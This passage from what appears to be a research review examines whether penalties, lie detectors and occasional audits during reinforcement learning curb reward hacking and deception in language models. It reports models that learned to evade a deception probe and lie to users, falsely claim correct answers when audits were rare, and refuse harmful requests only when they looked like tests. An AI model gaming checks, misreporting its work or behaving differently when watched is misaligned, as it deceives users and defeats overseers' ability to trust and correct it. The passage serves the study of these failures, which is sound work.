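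Most of the cheating that returned came from a few seeds, and an evaluation at step 120 would have missed it. A different detector, which used 22 simple features of the programs and tests, remained effective for 240 steps, with cheating at 1.2%. Jiang and colleagues tested only the pressure that the penalty creates, so a model that deliberately tried to get around HackTrace might do better.

### Training with a lie detector

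In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied dishonest answers using 65,000 examples they built. In each, a user asks about information in the model's prompt, and there is a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong recently, and the prompt mentions that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

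Researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples to detect deception and used it to help label the rest. A truthful reply scored +1, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored +2. The researchers trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on the resulting preferences, using at least two seeds.

The outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, the training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. GRPO sometimes produced models that evaded the detector and deceived users more than 85% of the time, but it produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of reply pairs, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

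A simple average of the rewards would predict honesty more often. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies at random, a lie earns 2 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the truth earns whenever *d* is above one third. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies as they varied the rate of false alarms, so lying should have earned less than the truth at nearly every setting, though only slightly less at the lowest detection rates.

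The missing factor is probably exploration. GRPO lets the model try many replies, so it can find the kinds of lie that the detector tends to miss, which lowers the detection rate on the lies it tells. DPO gives it much less opportunity to do this. A strong KL penalty also limits the search, and it helped here because the reference model was already fairly honest. If the reference model often lied, the same penalty could preserve the lying.

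### Occasional audits

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a game in which a model answers questions and reports whether its answers are correct. The reward depends on these reports, and audits check only some of them. When audits were infrequent, models learned to claim their answers were correct whether or not they were.

The stopping-point formula explains why. Suppose that claiming to be correct earns a reward of 1, admitting an error earns 0, and an audit that exposes a false claim subtracts *L*. If *p* is the audit rate, a false claim earns 1 − *pL* on average, which is more than admitting the error earns until *p* reaches 1/*L*. Developers therefore have to audit every claim if *L* is 1 but only a tenth of them if *L* is 10, although GRPO can weaken rare, heavy penalties.

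IBM Research gives no audit rates or penalty sizes, so the result can't be used to test this threshold. The result suggests that honest behaviour in audited episodes fails to carry over when audits are too rare and the model can't predict which reports will be audited. Although the audited episodes favour honesty, the unaudited ones reward lying more often.

In another game, models could tell testing from ordinary use by the writing style of the harmful requests. They learned to refuse requests in the style associated with testing and to comply with those in the style associated with ordinary use, where complying still earned reward.

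### What the behaviour doesn't reveal

None of these experiments measured the motive behind the behaviour. Qwen3-4B wrote its programs without reasoning first, and it almost never hacked at the start. It could have found the loophole by chance and repeated what worked, without any representation of how training would score it. In that case, a penalty would prevent or remove a narrow habit, and the result would be weak evidence about a model that already chooses outputs by predicting its grader. In discussing its own results, *Countdown-Code* similarly argues that reward hacking needs only a loophole, while scheming also requires the model to pursue goals of its own.

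The prompt's instructions make the motive in HackTrace even harder to identify. They told the model to pass the tests by any means and named the shortcut as acceptable, so the model may have cheated because it was doing as it was told. Without this permission, the untrained model took shortcuts in 0.9% of attempts, compared with 22% with it. The penalty may have taught the model to ignore part of its instructions rather than strengthened an aligned motive.

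Honest behaviour is just as ambiguous, because a model that tells the truth when the detector is good could value honesty or could have learned that lies get caught. Moya and colleagues' audit correction raised the share of correct answers, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Højmark and colleagues' test uses two copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about the grader. Running it before and after training with a penalty could help separate these explanations. If the penalty weakens the gaming motive, the copies should behave more alike after training. If it changes only the model's predictions, a new belief about the grader should still change the model's behaviour as much as before, and telling the model that the detector is off might immediately bring back the old exploit.
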